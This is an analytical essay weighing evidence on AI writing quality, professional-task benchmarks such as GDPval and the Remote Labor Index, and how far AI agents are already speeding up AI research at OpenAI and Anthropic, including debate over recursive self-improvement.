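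A further study seems to show that different companies' models have converged on one level of quality, but it did not test prose. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people put 62 questions to ten models from late 2025 and early 2026. The questions covered reasoning, mathematics, coding, conversation, safety and professional knowledge. Without knowing which model had answered, the participants rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully each answer matched one that experts had approved. The researchers converted the ratings to a percentage:

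deviation = (5 − rating) / 4

Eight models fell between 77.6% and 80.5%. Claude and Gemini were far outside that range, at 47.0% and 49.4%. A good answer that took a different approach from the reference could score badly. ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, deviated by 79.6% in mathematics, about the same as in conversation. Because the model is strong at mathematics, this suggests that the ratings measured resemblance to the reference more than quality. The eight models tended to lose marks on the same questions, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.95, which could result from similar training. But two models can both differ from a reference without resembling each other, and a single round of ratings can't show whether performance has levelled off.

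### Blind comparisons with trained writers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) avoided the problems of Altman's single story. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and asked them for passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 famous authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Each writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

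The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the copy to turn each description back into the excerpt. They left out the original passages they had based the test on.

Readers then saw one human passage and one AI passage, without labels, and chose the better one. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. Together they made 10,920 choices.

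The paper reports the results as odds ratios, which look more extreme than the choices behind them. Its ratio divides the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds that the reader picks the human one. If p is the share of choices that go to the AI:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

For writing quality, experts' odds ratio for the prompted models was 0.13, which works out at 27% of choices for the AI. These are the approximate shares for each comparison:

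| Readers | Question | AI share, prompted models | AI share, fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Experts | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Public | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| Public | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

Experts preferred the human writers' prose to the prompted models' by almost three to one, but they preferred the fine-tuned models' prose to the human writers' 58% of the time, with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%. When the researchers pooled both groups of readers, the fine-tuned models beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, and clearly for 21.

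The public's answers help explain how preference training could go wrong. These readers thought the prompted models wrote better than trained writers did, so a company that collected preferences from people like them would reward prose that experts dislike. Their average preference would also be a poor guide for training a distinctive writer, because they barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement about the quality of the prompted models' passages was 0.08 among the public and 0.41 among the experts.

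Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz in The New York Times, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. That matches their result for the public, but it doesn't show what experts would choose.

Judges of literary prizes may have unintentionally put AI fiction to a harder test. In October 2026 a story won the Caine Prize for African Writing, and days later the journalist Vauhini Vara suggested in The Atlantic that AI had probably helped to write it, according to Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn't It?* (2026). Pangram, a program that detects AI text, had flagged the story. The author's agency says the work is his own, and the organisers' investigation was still open in mid-November, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature*. Pangram also flagged four winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize from 2025 and 2026, and none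 from the previous 13 years. The four writers denied using AI. The Commonwealth Foundation examined their drafts and notes and concluded that nobody had used AI to write the winning stories.

Outsiders can't tell whether Pangram or the writers are right, because the Foundation has kept its evidence confidential. If Pangram is right, AI prose has beaten human entries before expert judges, though nobody knows how much a person edited it. If the writers are right, the cases are not evidence about AI. The Algorithmic Bridge believes the detector but concludes that the judges have poor taste, not that AI produced great writing.

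### What the fine-tuning result implies

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on one author's books changed the experts' verdict. This may be because GPT-4o could already write well but post-training had made its prose bland, or because imitating a given author is easier than producing something original.

Several findings support the post-training explanation. Fine-tuning and generating the text together typically cost $81 per author, a tiny fraction of the cost of training GPT-4o. Results were no better for authors with more text to train on, which would be odd if the model had been learning a skill it lacked. Pangram detected 97% of the prompted models' passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés had helped give the prompted passages away, but they did not measurably do so for the fine-tuned ones. Piper similarly finds that newer models write better when she asks them to predict the next scene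 than when she asks them to write one, which she says sets off their usual mannerisms.

If post-training is the obstacle, companies could fix it cheaply but have mostly chosen not to. Friedman's account of their priorities would explain that choice. The public's preference for the default style would too, because a company that sells one model to everyone has little reason to please a few experts.

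The study's design also supports the imitation explanation. The researchers told the models what should happen in each passage and whose voice to use, so the models did not have to invent a plot, subject or style. The human writers were also imitating, but they worked from 20 samples while the model had the complete works, and they may write better in their own voices. Among experts, fine-tuning raised the AI's share by 45 points for style but only 31 for quality, as one would expect if mimicry accounted for much of the gain. The passages, at 450 words, were also too short to test whether a story holds together. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that models of the time could not sustain a long narrative without human help, but expected that to change.

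Both explanations are probably partly right. The result is good evidence that an LLM from 2024 could write short passages at least as well as trained writers imitating the same authors, so mediocre sentences were not a fixed limit of LLMs. It is poor evidence about originality, because the study required almost none. A better test would be to fine-tune a model on good fiction in general, have it write complete stories with no author to copy or outline to follow, and ask expert readers to compare them with stories that skilled writers had written in their own voices. If the experts still chose the AI's stories about half the time, imitation alone would not explain the result.

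## Paid professional work

Blind comparison by experts works for office documents as well as for fiction. In September 2025 OpenAI used it to compare AI models with experienced professionals, and the best model matched or beat the professionals nearly half the time. A month later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, reported that the best AI agent had completed only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a standard a client would accept.

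### How the researchers chose and graded the work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, chosen because they have large total wages and consist mostly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own jobs and supplied a finished version of each. In one task, an account manager prepares a price quote for medical equipment. In another, a supervisor at a firm of private investigators turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

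For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers, mostly on the online marketplace Upwork. They kept 240 projects after checking that each brief and its files contained enough information to do the job. They left out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index (RLI) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
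| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| What the model receives | Full instructions, often with reference files | The client's brief and input files |
| Who judges | Experts in the same occupation | Three trained evaluators per project |
| What counts as success | The judge prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | The work is as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it |

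Windfall Trust, in *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree*, suggested that GDPval's detailed instructions help the models, while real freelance briefs leave things out. GPT-5 did do worse when OpenAI cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their length, mainly because it struggled to work out what the task required. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that both tests supply all the necessary information, so missing information can't explain most of the gap.

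The kind of output probably explains more of the gap between GDPval and the RLI. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well. The RLI includes only projects whose results evaluators can see or hear in a web viewer, so it leans towards multimedia, where models are weaker. Even in 2025, the agents' few successes on the RLI included written reports and data gathering, the projects most like GDPval's tasks.

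### The scores so far

On the 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI graded and published, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat experienced professionals in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), so it won more than twice as often as it lost. This is good evidence against the mediocrity claim for self-contained office tasks, although judges agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so some of the wins reflect the judges' taste.

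Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, has since run GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks. Its version of the test compares models only with one another, so it doesn't show how often Astra would beat a professional.

The best RLI score has risen much faster:

| Date | Best agent | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
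| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from the 10 November leaderboard, as reported in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5.2's 41.3% is about six points, so chance can't explain its lead. But no other model is close, and the field as a whole has improved less than the record suggests.

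Some of the rise also comes from a better harness. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts until they were good enough or the budget ran out. The model matters too. In the same setup, GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects and Fable 5 completed 15.8%, though its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for GPT-5.5.

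The grading may also become less reliable as the work improves. Evaluators spent 11 minutes on average judging projects that had taken people 29 hours. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement was easy when nearly every project failed. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. At a 41% success rate there are many more close calls, and a quick inspection could miss a flaw that would make a client reject the work.

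### One bad file in a good package

One RLI project is a new bathroom design. The client supplies 12 files, including a scanned property plan, and wants a floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of the finished room. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model it also delivered was misshapen and had no surface textures.

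The Center for AI Safety's summary of the brief includes no requirement that the picture show the room in the 3D model. A professional would take that for granted, because the client will use the picture to decide what to buy and build. If the bath in the picture is too long for the real wall, the client may not find out until it arrives. Someone who graded the files separately might give most of them good marks and one a poor mark, but the client can't use the package, so it counts as a complete failure on the RLI.

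Errors therefore compound across the linked parts of a project, as they do over the steps of a long task. In the original RLI results, 46% of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files and 15% contained inconsistencies. Some had more than one of these problems. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Finding such flaws also takes skill. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older models matched human evaluators' rate. The automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shape of the room, and AI judges are still poor at operating that kind of software.

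### Average quality and serious failures

A win rate shows how often judges prefer the AI's work, but not how bad the rest is. Suppose a professional's usable work is worth $600 per job and one job in 100 is unusable. An AI model's usable work is worth $700, but one job in ten is unusable. Judges would prefer the AI's work about 90% of the time. Whether a client should prefer it depends on what happens when a failure gets through:

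| Cost of each failure | Average value per job, professional | Average value per job, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $594 | $630 |
| $400 | $590 | $590 |
| $5,000 | $544 | $130 |

OpenAI asked a second group of experts to review the GDPval work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. In about half of their ratings, the experts judged GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker, and in 23% they judged it better. In another 29% they judged it unfit for use, including about 3% where it would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so up to about 18% of all its GDPval work was unfit for use, including up to about 2% that would have been catastrophic.

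Those rates would be unacceptable in many jobs. But Patwardhan and colleagues did not ask how often the professionals' own work was unfit for use, so the severity ratings can't show whether GPT-5 was more dangerous than the people it might replace. A later model's higher win rate also doesn't show that it makes fewer catastrophic errors, because it could have gained all its extra wins by improving work that was already acceptable.

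Even occasional serious failures are expensive, because someone has to check everything. OpenAI calculated the expected time when a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

On average, a professional needs 404 minutes to do a GDPval task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 takes about four and a half minutes and has a win rate of 39%. If the professional reviews every attempt and redoes the 61% of tasks that GPT-5 doesn't win, the average total is 360 minutes per task. GPT-5 is 90 times faster than the professional, but using it makes the work only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the work would take longer than without AI.

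If GPT-5 succeeded every time and the professional still reviewed everything, the work would be 3.6 times faster. Nearly all the remaining time would be review, and the professional could safely review less only with good evidence that serious errors were rare. The calculation somewhat understates the model's benefit, because companies also review people's work and a professional can often repair a draft without starting again. But it also leaves out the damage from any catastrophic error that the reviewer misses.

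### What firms report

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about their employers' use of AI. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue said their employer was scaling up AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% the year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

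Among respondents from organisations of all sizes, 37% said AI had contributed anything to earnings before interest and tax, about the same as in 2025. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its value significant, also unchanged from 2025. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

Flat returns are weak evidence that the models aren't good enough, though that may be part of the reason for them. GDPval's arithmetic shows how a model that does much of a task well can still save little time. Redesigning the work around AI may save more time, but takes longer to put in place. Nearly three quarters of the firms with the largest gains had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. This doesn't prove that redesign caused the gains, since better-run firms may be better at both. One respondent in five also said that operating costs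 had limited their organisation's use of AI.

The 37% is also a share of respondents, so it would stay the same if the firms already benefiting doubled their gains. Earnings can also stay flat if competition leads firms to pass their savings on to customers. The survey closed on 8 June, five months before Fable 5.2 completed 41% of the RLI projects, so it can't show what firms will do with models of that quality.

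The encouraging figures are no stronger as evidence. People are poor judges of their own productivity. METR found that developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A firm can also expand its use of agents because its competitors have, before it knows whether the agents work.

Freelance markets give more direct evidence, because a client who is satisfied with AI can stop hiring. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level postings on Upwork fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. But clients may accept a worse logo if it costs almost nothing, so falling demand doesn't prove that AI matches a professional. Demand can also move to other work. OpenAI and Upwork's joint study *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026) finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours, though both companies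 have an interest in that conclusion.

### What would be stronger evidence

Judging the work AI produces is a better way to measure its ability than surveying firms about adoption or profits. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many kinds of task, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. However, the study covers only tasks that a language model could plausibly do in text.

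A still better test would randomly assign jobs arriving at real firms to either a professional or an AI agent. Both could ask the client questions and revise their work. Clients would decide whether to accept the work without knowing who had done it, and months later researchers would count the errors that had come to light and measure what they had cost. The professionals' failures would count the same way as the AI's.

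Such a test would have to be large, because the failures that matter most are rare. OpenAI published 220 tasks from GDPval. If a model made no catastrophic errors in that many independent tasks, researchers could be 95% confident only that its true rate of such errors was below about 1.4%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 tasks with no catastrophic errors.

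## AI research done by AI

If AI can do AI research well, it may find the new techniques that critics say LLMs need, so the critics could be right without progress slowing down. If AI can only carry out people's ideas faster, progress still depends on how often people have good ones. AI research therefore matters more to forecasts than any other work that LLMs do. It also includes both kinds of task on which Mukunda and Yudkowsky disagree, those with results a program can check, such as writing code that makes training faster, and those without, such as judging whether an experiment was worth running.

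### What OpenAI and Anthropic claim

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI defines this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system that completed only one in ten multi-day tasks might qualify. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that would also work under human supervision.

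The same month, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervise this work too. A measure like this can rise very quickly because work that Claude almost leads isn't counted at all, so a small increase in Claude's contribution can add a lot to the total.

OpenAI and Anthropic both used AI to measure themselves. OpenAI had an agent classify whether its researchers' requests had succeeded, and excluded requests whose outcome was uncertain. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence. METR's objections included the sample size, the coarse questions and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them.

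In October, OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. This shows that researchers want the agents, but they could use them much more without making many more discoveries.

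OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Although the choice was hypothetical, these answers are somewhat better evidence than reports of how productive people feel, because the staff had to weigh the agents against something else they need.

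### How often the agents succeed

The most useful figures in OpenAI's November update show how often agents completed researchers' requests without help. The last two rows of this table are rough estimates from fitting a logistic curve like METR's to the two success rates, treating the shorter tasks as 2.8 hours long and the longer ones as 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
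| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated task length at 50% success | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Estimated task length at 80% success | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is faster than METR's long-run trend but slower than its recent one. The 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents got much better at long tasks but, on this estimate, not much more dependable on short ones. Both 80% figures could easily be wrong, because they are far below two hours, where the published data start.

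Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of requests to monitor training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 35% of requests to launch a training run, 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing models, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run the models. Tests can check much of that code, so these results don't fit the simple rule that AI does best wherever a program can check the result. But monitoring requests may also be shorter or simpler. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives rates for broader categories, which range from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure, with analysis at 58%.

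OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If a team divides its requests evenly between monitoring and writing code for running models, agents with October's success rates will complete 52% of them. If the team then learns to send three monitoring requests for every coding request, the same agents will complete 65.5%. In September, however, OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

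### Whether 80% success stops at 16 minutes

The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam thinks these figures show that forecasters have greatly overestimated AI. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but the chart covers only one period, so it shows no trend. Naam says projections based on benchmarks give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's, or about nine hours, and 41 times as long as Google's, or about six hours.

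His 16 minutes is higher than the figure OpenAI's data give directly. He raised it to allow for requests that were ambiguous or impossible and for faults in the tools the agents used. The adjustment favours the models, so he can't have used it to exaggerate his case. It is also a reasonable one to make. If a tenth of the requests are impossible, agents that complete 72% of all requests have completed 80% of the possible ones. Applying this to the October curve above shows how much depends on the number of impossible requests:

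| Share of requests that are impossible | Task length at 80% success on the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 16 min |
| 10% | 32 min |
| 20% | 56 min |

The curve gives 16 minutes without any adjustment, so its agreement with Naam's adjusted figure is partly luck. Naam says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions. But OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, even though people had prepared them for a public test. Researchers' everyday requests could well be broken as often.

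His comparison with benchmark horizons is not like for like, because the nine hours and six hours are projections. METR has not measured these models at 80% success. The projections assume that the horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI, as it roughly did among the models METR tested. The gap is smaller with a measured horizon. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model, was four hours, 15 times Naam's 16 minutes.

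METR and OpenAI also measure task length differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the field could be as much as ten times faster. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long "a human" would take. If that means a researcher who knows the code, a task that OpenAI puts at 16 minutes could take two hours and 40 minutes by METR's measure. A full tenfold correction would reduce Naam's gaps of 33 and 41 to about three and four, and the gap with Mythos Preview to 1.5. Naam correctly replies that his gaps are much larger than tenfold, but the difference in timing methods could still account for most of each gap.

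Another difference is that METR lets the model finish alone, while a researcher at OpenAI can step in at any time. In the six months before the September post, people intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of those agents would have failed without help, but a busy researcher may also correct an agent that would later have found its own mistake. Counting every intervention as a failure therefore makes the agents look somewhat less capable than they are.

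Naam is right that METR's horizon is not the length of job that a company can hand to a model without checking the work. His figures are weaker evidence that the models are less able than the benchmarks suggest. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projected. The estimates above support him on the 80% horizon, but at 50% success the same data show growth roughly in line with METR's.

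### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The companies could also demonstrate that AI speeds up research by showing that their models now improve faster. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 interviews. It concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate draws on a 1.9-fold rise in the growth rate of Anthropic's capability index. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that the true factor could be closer to 1.3 or 3.

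*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considers that share very uncertain. If the current speed is twice the old speed and the 80% applies to the increase, AI adds 80% of the old speed and other causes add 20%. If the current speed is only 1.3 times the old speed, AI adds 24%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

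Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company as a whole could still move only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and doesn't help with the rest:

total speed = 1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) = 2.0

If AI did its 55% of the work instantly, the total speed-up would rise only to 2.2 times. A much larger speed-up would require AI to take over the other 45% too. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks in its own research.

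There are several reasons to doubt that AI has doubled the pace. METR says that Anthropic's index may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also says that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. If the normal rate were a quarter higher than the one METR used, a 1.9-fold acceleration would shrink to 1.5-fold. Naam says that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

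OpenAI's figures suggest that the doubling may not apply to the whole field. On its internal version of the ECI, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. If the two scales match, that is an acceleration of 17%. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so if agents alone were enough to double the pace, OpenAI should have seen a larger increase. But METR's estimate for Anthropic includes unreleased models. Anthropic's own earlier estimate, which left out the newest of them, was an acceleration by a factor of 1.7, and its July to October models may have benefited most from AI help.

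Outsiders can't settle this because they can't see the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a road map. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but says "it's hard to say exactly how much".

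METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration of its AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic has a commercial reason to exaggerate Claude's abilities, but also a reason to understate them in a risk report.

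### Who has the ideas

Even a true doubling wouldn't show that AI can invent the techniques that critics consider necessary. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them and makes few contributions entirely by itself, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they named and said models had helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited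 people with all the ideas behind both models.

These are recollections from a few people, who may give too much credit to themselves or, since they work at a company that sells Codex, to Codex. They also don't show how important the ideas were. An adjustment that makes pretraining more efficient is useful, but the claim about new methods is about advances as large as reasoning models.

Researchers also told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. They said agents produce a lot of poor work that people have to review closely before using at scale. One pretraining researcher thought he was still better than the agents at choosing ideas, but had no confidence that this would last. High-level planning accounted for very little of the agents' output in OpenAI's September figures. This may be because agents plan badly, or just because people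 prefer to do the planning themselves.

Kirgis and colleagues tested research judgment more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have judged answers that differed from their own too harshly. But they knew the problems well, and the result matches what OpenAI's researchers say about taste.

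Agents do better when someone has already defined a score for them to improve. In August, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, agents that study how to make AI behave as people intend, did well at improving scores that people had chosen. Choosing a score that captures the real problem is a large part of research, and an agent's success at raising a score is weak evidence that it could have chosen that score itself.

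### What more agents add

Companies can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so the number of copies might make up for their weak judgment. About 10,000 agents worked on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. Naam, in an article on running agents in parallel, replies that we can't tell from this figure what the extra agents contributed. He argues that adding agents helps them get through many problems faster but does much less to help them solve harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, each tenfold increase in agents brought at best the same gain as the one before, and often a smaller one. He acknowledges that few such experiments have used large teams.

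He also points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If output grows as a power of input, the exponent is:

ln 1.6 / ln 124 = 0.10

At that rate, doubling the number of experiments would take over 1,000 times as many tokens.

The calculation probably understates the returns, because agents did so little of the work at the start. In mid-August OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. If their working time had grown 124-fold, they would have started at 0.025 days, and total labour, including people's, would have risen fourfold, from 1.025 to 4.1 days. The exponent would then be ln 1.6 / ln 4, or 0.34, so doubling the number of experiments would take about eight times the labour. Returns would still diminish, but far less steeply. This estimate assumes that a day of agent work equals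 a day of human work. The count of experiments also doesn't measure their quality, and access to computing power limits how many OpenAI can run.

The strength of these returns matters for recursive self-improvement, in which each improved AI does the next round of research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and each later one requires 50% more research. The table shows how long successive doublings would take under different assumptions about what twice as many researchers achieve.

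| Research speed after doubling the researchers | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times | 12 months | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 times | 12 months | 9.0 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 1.26 times (exponent 0.34) | 12 months | 14.2 | 16.9 | 20.0 |
| 1.07 times (exponent 0.10) | 12 months | 16.8 | 23.6 | 33.1 |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume a factor of two in their model of self-improvement. Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume 2.6. Naam objects that these are assumptions and that the measured returns are far lower. Progress accelerates only if doubling the researchers increases research speed by more than the increase in difficulty, which is 50% in this example. If each doubling of efficiency required only 20% more research, even a factor of 1.26 would be enough. The outcome therefore depends on both numbers, and nobody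 has measured either well.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the actual feedback loop, in which AI helps to improve AI, would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress very quickly compared with almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, is agnostic. He notes that the argument rests on many assumptions, and doubts that the question matters much in practice while the models keep improving so fast.

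Smith replies that experiments on parallel agents, which add copies of one model, can't show what a better model would do with the same number of copies. A thousand agents without research taste may be no better than ten at choosing a question, while a single copy of a successor with better taste might choose well.

METR's findings at Anthropic also bear on Naam's argument, though METR was not answering him. METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, and it says it is not confident in that conclusion. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public report. OpenAI or Anthropic could provide better evidence by giving the same unsolved research problems to teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. They would need to repeat the test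 with each new model and publish both failures and successes.

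## Whether further gains need new techniques

AI agents are poor at choosing new ideas, which would matter less if progress needed none. Critics have said since 2022 that it does need new ideas, and their opponents disagree. Each side claims that the years since have proved it right, largely because they disagree about which techniques are new.

### What counts as new

Scaling in the strict sense leaves the method unchanged. People who expect scaling to reach human-level AI often mean something looser, namely training large neural networks in any way that keeps turning more computing power into better performance. The main additions since GPT-4 look different under the two meanings:

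| Technique | Strict meaning | Loose meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | New in 2024, scaling since then | Scaling |
| Long reasoning before an answer | New in 2024, scaling since then | Scaling |
| Harnesses | New | Partly scaling, since the network does most of the work but programmers write the rules around it |
| Synthetic data (training text that a model generates) | Scaling if it only adds text, new if a checker selects it | Scaling |

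The first two rows change with time because a technique stops being new once it has been introduced. OpenAI changed its method when it trained o1 to reason at length, but spending ten times as much on the same training afterwards counts as scaling, even in the strict sense.

Synthetic data makes the two rows even harder to separate. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to a problem, a program discards the wrong ones, and the developer trains the model to imitate the rest. This procedure can go in either row, because it looks like ordinary pretraining on extra text but pushes the parameters in the same direction as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

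The critics were mostly right under the strict meaning, because OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, but so far they have been wrong under the loose one.

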